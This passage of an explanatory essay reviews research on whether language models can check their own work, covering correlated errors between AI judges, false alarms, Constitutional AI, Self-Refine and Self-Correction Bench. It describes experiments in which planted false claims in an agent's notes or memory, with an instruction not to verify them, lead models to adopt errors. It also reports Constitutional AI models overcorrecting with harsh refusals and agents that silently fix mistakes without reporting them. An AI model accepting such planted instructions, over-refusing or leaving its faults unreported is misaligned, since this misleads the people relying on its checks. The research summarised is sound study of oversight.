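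The number of people with the valid answer rose from 37 to 55. Part of this gain came from the design, because the switch had presented the valid answer as their own to everyone who had been wrong. If participants had rejected 58% of the arguments at random, about 44 would have ended up with the valid answer, so roughly 7 of the 18 extra valid answers required no skill. The other 11 reflect an ability to tell good arguments from bad. People reviewing their own work outside a laboratory rarely have the right answer presented to them as their own.

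The sample was also skewed, because 61% of those who answered correctly noticed the switch, compared with 30% of those who answered wrongly. The main result therefore describes people who were worse than average at the problem and had more errors to find.

The switch made people believe both that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves had reached a different conclusion. Trouche and colleagues point out that people examine an argument more thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments. A writer who rereads her essay and pretends that a stranger wrote it still agrees with it, so she may gain much less than the participants did.

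A later set of four experiments found that attribution does matter when there is no argument to examine. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, saw another participant's estimates, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured the weight people gave this advice as |f − i| / |a − i|, where i is the estimate labelled as the person's own, a is the advice and f is the final estimate. Someone who moves from 70 to 72 after seeing 80 gives the advice a weight of 0.2.

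In the second experiment, people gave genuine advice an average weight of 0.20 and their own estimate 0.80. But for two countries, the "advice" was the person's own earlier estimate, and the number labelled as their own was one they had given for a different country. People who didn't notice the switch gave their real estimate a weight of only 0.26. They favoured a number meant for another country because it was labelled as theirs, which is unlikely to have made them more accurate. In a fourth experiment, people were asked to answer quickly, and they favoured the number labelled as their own just as strongly.

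A voice attack such as "You're a failure" is more like these estimates than the logic problems, because it comes without an argument. If the same tendency applies, clients who attribute an attack to a parent may give it less weight even when it contains a sound warning, as Fred's did.

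## What probability theory says a second judge can add

The people in the experiments were judging arguments they had written themselves, no matter how the experimenters labelled them. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Probability theory shows how much it can help, given how often each judge errs and how often both err together.

### Two judges of the same false claim

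Suppose two language models read the same list of false claims, and each accepts or rejects every claim. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of the claims that each model wrongly accepts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases where both accept the same false claim. It happens at the rate

p1 p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1)) √(p2(1 − p2)),

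where ρ is the error correlation, which is 0 if the judges' errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same claims.

To derive this formula, we score each judge 1 for a claim it wrongly accepts and 0 for a claim it rejects. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the rate of false agreement. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, here p1 p2, plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The derivation doesn't depend on how language models work, so the formula holds for any two judges of a fixed list.

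If each judge accepts 20% of false claims, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. At a correlation of 1, both judges accept the same 20%, so the second catches nothing the first missed. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both judges would accept 9.8% of false claims at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second. At these error rates, replacing a critic from the same family with an equally accurate one from a different family would catch only 1.6 more of every 100 false claims.

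A critic's accuracy can matter more than its independence. If one judge's error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the correlation stays at 0.36, only 6.3% of false claims get past both judges. With both error rates at 20%, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.15 to get the same result. Even a smaller cut, from 20% to 15%, helps about as much as switching to a critic from another model family. If that unrelated critic accepts 30% of false claims, the share that gets past both judges rises to 10.8%, and the related critic would be the better choice.

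Judges' errors can also correlate without any shared training. Suppose two judges always get the easy half of the claims right, and each independently errs on 40% of the hard half. Each judge's overall error rate is 20%, and both err on 8% of all claims, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that some claims, such as popular misconceptions, are hard for every model, which would explain why using a judge from a different model family helps so little.

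The same limit applies to adding more judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39. At that level, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no panel would be equivalent to more than 2.6.

Applying the false-agreement formula directly requires knowing which claims are false, which is what the judges are supposed to find out. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without that knowledge by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72." A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. Someone without the answers can be sure of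 those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both judges reject the true claim, so their verdicts are consistent and look like correct ones.

### False alarms

If the generator is good, the critic reads far more right answers than wrong ones, so most of its flags can be false alarms even when it judges most answers of either kind correctly. For example, if a generator is right 90 times in 100, a critic that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will flag 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, so 9 of its 17 flags are false alarms.

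Now suppose an evidence check, such as running the program, keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 80% of the false ones. On average, that leaves 7.2 true flags and 1.8 false ones, so 80% of the remaining flags are right. The check also dismisses an average of 0.8 real errors that the critic had found.

Asking another critic to confirm each flag helps less than the evidence check. If the other critic has the same error rates, and the two critics' errors correlate at 0.36 on wrong answers and on right ones, they agree on about 7.0 true flags and 3.8 false ones. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 0.9 false flags. However, the evidence check's advantage in this example depends on the numbers assumed for it, and a poor test could do worse than a good critic.

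When errors are rarer, a larger share of a judge's flags are false. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented or garbled references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are bad, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best tools is correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more than half the bad references, but it had the highest share of correct flags, about 16%, because it flagged only 5% of the good references.

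When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up references, its false-alarm rate rose to about 3.4 times the earlier level. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, but every database lacks some real papers. A two-stage arrangement worked much better, with a rule-based program settling the clear cases and Sonnet checking only the rest. Together they flagged 99% of the bad references and 3.7% of the good ones, so if 2% of references were bad, about one flag in three would be right. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, and they treat this result as an upper limit.

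### What a critic's verdicts are worth

Lu and colleagues measure a critic's benefit by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the generator's answers that are right. The unchecked critic above accepts 81 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 97.6% of the answers it accepts are right. Of all the generator's answers, 90% are right, so the gain is about 7.6 points.

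The evidence check reduces this gain slightly. If users accept every answer whose flag the check removes, they accept 88.2 right answers and 2.8 wrong ones, for a gain of 6.9 points. But a programmer who has to read the flags would much prefer the checked critic. Verifier gain measures only the accepted answers, so a critic can score well while rejecting many right ones.

Lu and colleagues interpret the gain as the improvement when the generator tries again until the critic accepts an answer. False alarms then lead to extra attempts but don't lower accuracy. In a test with 144 pairings of generator and critic, the predicted gains matched the real ones more closely when the generator had up to ten attempts than when it had three. But this interpretation depends on the generator sometimes getting each problem right. If the 10 wrong answers come from 10 problems that it always gets wrong, trying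 again only gives the critic more chances to accept a wrong answer, and accuracy stays at 90%.

In self-critique, the generator usually revises a flagged answer instead of starting again, and it may spoil a right one. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate after revision:

e(1 − d r) + (1 − e) f b.

Here e is the original error rate, d the share of wrong answers the critic flags, r the share of those that the generator repairs, f the false-alarm rate, and b the share of right answers flagged by mistake that the generator breaks. Suppose the generator repairs half of the wrong answers that the unchecked critic flags and breaks 30% of the right answers that critic flags. Out of every 100 answers, the generator then repairs 4 and breaks 2.7, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.3%. With the evidence check, it repairs 3.6 and breaks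 about 0.5, and accuracy reaches 93.1%.

The same critic lowers accuracy if the generator starts out more accurate. At 97% accuracy, the generator would fix 1.2 answers and spoil 2.9. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that revision raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers it spoils, where p is the original accuracy. That multiple is 9 at 90% accuracy and 19 at 95%. The unchecked critic in this example stops helping once the generator is right about 93% of the time.

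Comparing accuracy before and after revision gives only the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number spoiled. In one published test, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Reitich points out that it could have spoiled 8 answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all 9 that were wrong. A developer needs to know which happened, because an evidence check might help a critic that finds every error but not one that finds none.

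### Why checking can be easier than producing

A critic with the same knowledge as the generator can be useful only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three cases in *The Future of Facts*. In computational problems such as Sudoku, finding a solution may take a long search, while checking one is quick. In factual questions, people and models may recognise a name they could not recall. In matters of taste, a reader can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it.

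Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They turn a base model into a judge by counting a text as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If wrong texts far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as this judge misclassifies texts. If the model generates errors 10% of the time, for example, the judge misclassifies at most about 5% of texts. But that rate is measured on a set of texts in which half are valid and half are errors picked uniformly at random, most of which the model would be unlikely to generate. A critic reviewing a model's own work sees errors the model was likely to generate, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that self-critique will work.

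The advantage can also be missing for facts. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. With too little training they could do neither, and with enough they could usually do both, so checking helps most in between. When the researchers then trained the models on a new answer to replace the old one, the models produced it but accepted both answers as correct. A critic trained this way would miss an outdated fact in someone else's work.

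In mathematics, a critic can check a proof one step at a time, whereas its author had to find the whole proof. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that when three leading models checked their own answers to very hard problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right. This is a modest achievement, because accepting every step would have made the two shares equal. Weaker models accepted nearly every step, which suggests that a critic needs some ability to solve the problems itself.

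Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. A generator needs only one right answer, but a critic may have to judge an unfamiliar one. To show that a program is faulty, the critic has to think of one case in which it fails, such as two clients with the same user number in the cache program described earlier. To be sure that a program is correct, the critic has to rule out every such case. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), models often failed to find an input that exposed a faulty program, even when they had a correct program to compare it with.

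### When the critic wrote the answer

The false-agreement formula describes two judges of a fixed set of claims. When a model judges its own output or another model's, the generator has chosen the claims. The generator has in effect already accepted every false claim in its answer, so the relevant error rate is how often the critic accepts those particular claims. The critic's error rate on an ordinary list of false claims may be a poor guide to this. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may correlate more strongly in this setting, which they didn't test.

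*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as judges of wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written the answer. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a critic that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own, so using the 20% figure for self-critique would badly understate the risk.

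In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to explain why generating a text might make its errors harder to detect. They start from a finding in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) that models often correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error in their own output.

Their theory concerns the hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. They assume that each step adds a smooth update to the state, and that there is a limit to how much any step can magnify a small change. They treat the model's own error as a small disturbance of the state. A matrix describes how each step stretches or shrinks disturbances, and the product of these matrices describes the effect of the whole text. They assume that one eigenvalue of this product is larger in size than all the others. Its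 size, the spectral radius r, indicates whether a disturbance in the worst direction grows or dies away. If the state were a single number, multiplying a disturbance by 1.1 at each of ten steps would make it 2.6 times as large, while multiplying it by 0.9 would shrink it to about a third.

According to their main theorem, the blind spot exists exactly when r is at least 1. They argue that a growing disturbance shifts the model's later predictions along with the error, so the mistaken continuation looks at least as likely as the correct one. An error in a user's message has no such effect in their theory, because they treat it as fixed text.

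The argument depends mostly on this difference in treatment, which is hard to justify. Once a model has generated a word, that word is fixed text too, and the model processes it much as it processes a user's words. The assumed update also doesn't match a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, where the additions run from layer to layer and later words draw on earlier ones through a separate mechanism called attention. And even if an error's effects grow, it doesn't follow that the model can't detect it, because larger effects could just as well make the error easier to notice.

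According to another of Petrova and Vejsiu's theorems, a word such as "Wait" should prompt a model to reconsider if its relative effect on the hidden state is greater than (1 − r)/(1 + r). They estimate this effect at 0.243 for "Wait" and explain its success using r = 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026. But by their main theorem, there is no blind spot to remove at r = 0.95. One exists only when r is at least 1, and they concede that the threshold is vacuous in that range.

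The reported r was above 1 in text models with large blind spots and below 1 in those with small ones. However, the models with small blind spots were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, while the others learned from worked examples. This difference in training could have produced both the lower r and the smaller blind spots, without one causing the other.

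## Experiments on models that criticise and revise their own work

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used self-critique to produce training data. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. Their method has two stages, and the model criticises its own answers only in the first.

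### The two stages of Constitutional AI

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers give it a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. They then ask it how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against the hacking. This all happens in one conversation, so the critic's context includes everything in the generator's.

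The requests come from a list of 16 principles, called the constitution, which Bai and colleagues say they chose ad hoc. Each prompt goes through four rounds, each using a principle drawn at random, so about 183,000 prompts produced more than 700,000 revisions. The researchers then trained a base model on the revised answers, but not the critiques, so that it would give such answers straight away. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

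In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model reads both answers along with a principle and chooses the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues use these choices, together with human ratings of helpfulness, to train a third model, the preference model. Its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The judge is therefore already separate from the generator in this stage. The feedback model is usually a base model that compares the two answers in a separate context, though it and the generator come from the same series of base models. In one variant, the feedback model was the helpful assistant, and it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results when they limited them to between 40% and 60%.

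The second stage also accounted for much of the reduction in harmfulness. People who compared the models in conversation judged those trained in both stages significantly less harmful than those trained only in the first. The success of Constitutional AI is therefore weak evidence that self-critique works.

Bai and colleagues tested the critiques more directly by also asking the model to revise its answer without criticising it first. They scored both kinds of revision with a preference model trained to recognise harmlessness. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The version with critiques also had the advantage of an extra step of computation, and neither version had outside feedback.

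Bai and colleagues found that some of their largest model's critiques were reasonable but that many contained "inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, probably because the model was asked to remove harmful content whatever the critique had claimed. They kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But an incorrect critique is a poor explanation of why the revision improved.

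A constitution gives the critic a standard but no facts about the case. A critic applying a principle against dangerous advice has to rely on what the model already knows to judge which dose of a medicine is dangerous. This matters little for the wifi request, where the harm is obvious from the text, but it would matter more for the cache program described earlier. A reviewer would learn what to look for from a rule to keep clients' data separate, but not that two clients can have the same user number.

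A standard can also make a model overcorrect. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, but helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers continued the second stage for too long, the model responded too harshly to harmful requests or added stock phrases telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Early gains and what explained them

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a similar cycle to improve individual answers without any training. A model writes an answer, then gives itself specific feedback on what to change and revises the answer for up to four rounds, with no outside feedback. Across three OpenAI models and seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

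This average combines very different measures. For conversational replies, GPT-4's scores of 25.4% and 74.6% are the shares of comparisons won by its first and revised replies. Two equally good versions would each have scored 50%, so the 49-point gap is not a rise in quality from a fixed starting point. The gain is easier to interpret in a task that required the model to include up to 30 given words in a text, where GPT-4's coverage rose from 15% to 45%.

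Self-critique brought almost no gain in maths. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong, but its feedback on 94% of all the problems was that everything looked good, so it must have missed at least three-quarters of its errors. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

Madaan and colleagues also had the models revise without feedback. When ChatGPT tried to make programs faster, it succeeded on 24.8% of them without feedback and 27.5% with it. Feedback helped much more when ChatGPT had to rewrite a review to express the opposite opinion, raising its score from 0 to 43.2. To control roughly for the extra computation, the researchers compared the revised answers with four separate first attempts by ChatGPT. People preferred the revised answer to all four, though the total computation may still have differed.

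Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that earlier successes in self-correcting reasoning depended on hidden help. Some studies had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions as soon as it was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after up to two rounds of revision.

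Random guessing would have achieved nearly as much. Each question has five options, so a model told that its answer is wrong has four left to try. Two different random guesses would include the right answer half the time and raise accuracy to 87.9%. Most of the reported gain therefore requires no ability to criticise an answer.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same test fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction. In the same paper, GPT-4's right answers in maths fell from 191 to 183 after one round, as mentioned earlier, and to 178 after a second. The maths prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wording with GPT-4-Turbo, whose maths score fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91% after two rounds, depending on the wording. The original wording probably caused some of the decline,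 but none of the prompts they tried produced a gain.

In another experiment, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems by criticising each other's answers. This time the comparison matched the number of responses. With nine responses, the debate solved 83.0% of the problems, while a majority vote among nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the *Self-Refine* task of writing text that includes a list of words, and found that the original prompt had not clearly asked the model to include all of them. When they added this instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the words, compared with 67.0% after self-correction in the original study. Self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%. The feedback in the original study had mostly supplied the missing instruction.

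Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed work up to May 2024 and found the same problems in the wider literature. No major study showed a model reliably improving its best first answers on general tasks just by being asked for feedback. They concluded that the problem is usually poor feedback, because models can revise well when the feedback is reliable, for example when it comes from suitable tools. Training on large sets of feedback also helped.

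They identified some exceptions, such as tasks whose answers a model can check in parts. For example, a model listing politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question. They also recommended comparing self-correction with methods that use a similar amount of computation, which many studies had not done.

Kamoi and colleagues count *Constitutional AI* among the unfair tests because nobody had asked the model to be harmless when it wrote its first answers. The objection is sound if the paper's revisions are meant to show that models can correct their best work. It matters less for Bai and colleagues' purpose, since they deliberately produced harmful answers to revise into training examples.

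### Removing the critique

These early studies used models that are now several generations old. Later researchers have tested more precisely whether a critique adds anything to a second attempt, by keeping the revision step but removing the critique.

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found that critiques consistently helped. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on five kinds of task, without outside feedback. Compared with revision alone, adding critiques from the smallest model raised scores by an average of about 10 percentage points in meeting planning, 8 in logic puzzles and 5 in summarising news.

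In one planning task, someone needed to spend 75 minutes with Ronald, but the first plan allowed only 60. The smallest critic flagged this, and the largest also flagged that Nancy's meeting started before she was available. Across the logic puzzles, human reviewers judged that 64% of the smallest critic's comments and 70% of the largest critic's were not misleading, so the much larger critic was only slightly more reliable.

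Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit can't come only from extra computation. But their comparison doesn't establish this, because the version with a critique calls a model three times and the version without one only twice. A fairer control would replace the critique with another plain revision. The critic was also often a smaller model than the generator, so most of these results concern a separate critic from the same family rather than self-critique in the strict sense.

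The size of the model making the revisions mattered more than the size of the critic. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers were worse than the first ones. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser had changed parts that were already right. In *Self-Refine*, by contrast, bad feedback caused 94% of the 35 failures examined. The difference is understandable, because the revisers in *Self-Refine* were large OpenAI models, while Yang and colleagues analysed only their weakest reviser.

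Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, found smaller benefits in maths. Their method has a model write eight solutions, put each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and take a majority vote. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, their smallest model scored 29.4% with a simple vote among eight solutions. It scored 58.0% with the full method and 55.6% without the critiques, so only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained depended on the critiques.

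Critiques added between 0 and 6.7 points across the ten comparisons of this kind. The largest gain came from a test with 30 problems, so it amounts to two more right answers. None of the models had outside feedback. With critiques, each solution took 13 calls to the model, compared with 9 without them and 1 in the simple vote. Given Huang and colleagues' result for debate, a vote among many more solutions might have closed some of the gap.

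Telling a model what to look for can make its revision more useful. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) tested GPT-5 on qualitative analysis, in which researchers label passages of text with short codes. On one dataset, a plain revision raised the match rate for these codes from 23.6% to 32.3%. The rate rose to 44.4% when the reviser had to take a theoretical perspective, and to 46.9% with an applied one. Both kinds of revision used one extra pass, so the further gain didn't come from an additional attempt. The perspective gave the reviser a standard to apply, as a constitution does, without adding new facts.

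Critique can also worsen results on simple tasks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that a data-processing system solved 64 of 100 simple database tasks with neither critique nor revision, but 59 with critique alone. With revision, it solved 68 without critique and 61 with it. The critic raised unlikely cases, such as a search that returns no results, and the system introduced errors while guarding against them. The version with neither critique nor revision was also 14 times faster than the full system. The differences of five and seven tasks could be partly due to chance.

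The instruction given to the reviser can do even more damage. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a model got 95.1% of 164 short programming tasks right at its first attempt. When a second call told it to rewrite every answer, accuracy fell to 66.5%. A prompt that let it keep a good answer raised accuracy to 96.3%. Both versions used the same number of calls, so the difference came from the wording. The researchers also tested a filter to decide which answers needed a second call, but it selected only one, although eight of the first answers were wrong.

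The most favourable result without outside feedback comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), in which a model repeatedly judged its own plans and tried again when it found them wrong. In one version, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 64.0% over ten rounds. The best version took a vote among several critiques in each round and counted a tie as "wrong". Planning is a promising task for self-critique because a model can check each step against the rules. But the final plans used more computation than the first ones, so the gain may partly come from having more attempts.

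Unlike most of the models above, the one in *AudioRSI* had outside feedback, because its training also rewarded correct final answers. Removing the self-critique from the reward lowered accuracy on questions about speech and other sounds but not on questions about music. The version without self-critique in its reward also did not have to compare attempts, so the two versions probably did not use the same amount of computation.

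In the same study, replacing the self-critic with an external judge that never changed lowered performance by about one percentage point. The judge was also a different model, so the drop may not mean that self-critique is better than using a separate critic. The researchers therefore tested how often the critic should be replaced with a newer copy of the model in training. Moderate intervals worked best, with similar results for 200 and 500 training steps. Replacing the critic every 1,000 steps lost most of the benefit of self-critique, and replacing it every 50 steps lost all of it.

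### Models that check themselves while solving

Newer reasoning models often criticise their work without a separate request. They write long working notes before answering, with remarks such as "I should check" or "let me reconsider". In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these remarks in four models that solved maths problems without outside feedback, and used GPT-5 to classify each step of the notes.

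Steps in which a model reflected on its own reasoning often made up about a third or more of the notes. Some changed the whole approach to the problem, while others rechecked an earlier result. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these reflective steps were rechecks, and the share was higher on easier problems, where there was presumably less to correct.

About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result and changed nothing. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that models check too much. But the figure doesn't show how good the checking is, because GPT-5 labelled what each recheck did, not whether it missed an error. A perfect checker would also confirm 95% of results if 95% of them were right. And if one recheck in ten corrects a real mistake, checking may be well worthwhile in a long solution, where a single mistake can ruin the answer.

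The researchers then tested whether models could skip some of these checks. They built a store of past rechecks, which GPT-5 had labelled as useful or unnecessary. When a model began a recheck similar to ones that had rarely found errors, the system prompted it to move on. This shortened the output by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. The result supports using evidence about which checks find errors to skip some of them, but not removing self-checking altogether.

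### Judging by the same concepts

A critic may also disagree with the generator because the model applies a concept differently in the two roles. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) first defined a model as consistent if it judges its own answer to be correct. A model that approves everything would get a perfect score under this definition. The researchers called it naive and changed it by adding randomness to the request for an answer or for a judgement.

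Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether the result had that property. For example, a model might have to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then solve the new question. If it chooses another option, it either wrote the question badly or answered it wrongly, and the test can't show which.

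The scores are corrected for chance using the formula (C − p)/(1 − p), where C is the rate of agreement and p is the rate expected from guessing. If a model's answers agree 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test, its score is 0.6. The average score was 0.89 when models had to give a valid example of a concept, but 0.60 when they had to list several. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then answered that the line did not have all of them.

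Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After adjusting for medical knowledge, they found that more consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes. A consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The models had no outside feedback, and the study did not need to match computation because it compared models rather than methods of improving answers.

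The pattern holds across models but not across concepts within a single model, where consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model repeated mistakes involving that concept. The main result therefore depends largely on differences between ten models, which may differ in many other ways. It also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it.

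Some of the apparent consistency may just be a tendency to approve. A model that nearly always answers "yes" when asked whether its work meets a requirement will score well on many of these tests but miss its own errors, which could explain why consistent models repeated more medical mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from a stable grasp of the concepts.

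## Experiments that change only who the work seems to come from

A model that approves its own mistake may lack the knowledge to find it, or may have that knowledge but not apply it to its own work. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing the model the same mistake twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. If it corrects only the version attributed to someone else, it had the knowledge but did not apply it to its own work. Trouche and colleagues ran a similar test on people by presenting participants' own arguments as another person's.

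### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, the independent researcher Ken Tsui tested 14 models that answer without first writing out long reasoning. Tsui put a wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, a model corrected the answer to 2 when the user's message gave 1 + 1 as 3, but when its own reply began with the same error, it ended the reply without correcting it.

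The test includes 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths problems with an error planted in the worked solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui measured how often each model reached the right answer despite the error, and defined the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

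On the school problems, the models' average accuracy was 88.1% when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own reply. These averages give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%, where 0 would mean that the location of the error made no difference. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over all the models and problem sets.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Accuracy on the school problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. The models could therefore correct errors in their own replies without any change of attribution. But every item in the test contains an error, so a prompt that always made models reconsider would score well, and the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

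Reasoning models, which do write such notes, had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without notes. It recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply without them and 84.3% with them. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five widely used collections of training examples for ordinary models, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

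To test this explanation, Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, and its blind spot fell by 76%. Over 98% of the examples came from subjects other than maths, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more maths. However, the blind spot is calculated by comparing accuracy on the model's own errors with accuracy on the user's, so part of the fall came from the model getting worse at handling the user's errors. On the school problems, its accuracy with errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy with errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. If accuracy with the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot after training would have been 44% instead of 35%.

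Tsui also found that, in two small models, the hidden state just after an error differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or in the model's reply. Subtracting this difference while Llama continued its own reply raised its accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, but a random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" barely changed the hidden state in this direction, so it must prompt corrections in some other way.

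An important weakness of the experiment is that the model's task also differs between the two locations. A user who gives a wrong answer invites a response to it, but nobody has asked the model to check a reply it has just finished. Tsui therefore claims only that the error's place in the conversation matters, and makes no claim about authorship.

Planted errors may also be easier to correct than the errors a model makes itself. Tsui took errors that three small models had left uncorrected in their own answers and put them in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to correct the errors.

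Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, dealt with the first weakness by telling an agent to audit its reasoning every time. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the notes the agent writes for itself. In other versions, they also repeated the claim outside the notes, in a user's message, a calculator's output or a block of text labelled "memory". In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task they tried, mostly with 30 problems each, at least one of these versions made the agent significantly more likely to say the claim was wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the notes, which they tested on one model, added only about 7 points, so the repetition itself explains little of the rise.

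The agents' final answers did not become more accurate when they rejected the false claim more often. Llama 3.3 never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the agent's own notes, but rejected it in 86.7% of maths problems when it was also in the memory block. Its final answers were right 70% of the time with the notes alone and 56.7% with the memory block added. With only 30 problems, that difference could be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate change in accuracy. The agent had often worked out the right value without mentioning the earlier mistake. That omission would matter to a programmer who relies on a reviewer to report faults, but not to someone who wants only the final answer.

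The wording of the label also mattered. Another model, Qwen2.5, rejected 70% of the false claims labelled "memory" but only 30% of those with a nonsense label in the same place. One added sentence could undo the benefit of an outside source. On problems it had previously solved, Qwen adopted a false claim from the memory block only 3.3% of the time, but the rate rose to 70% when Chen and colleagues told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it.

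### Rating a patch in the same conversation

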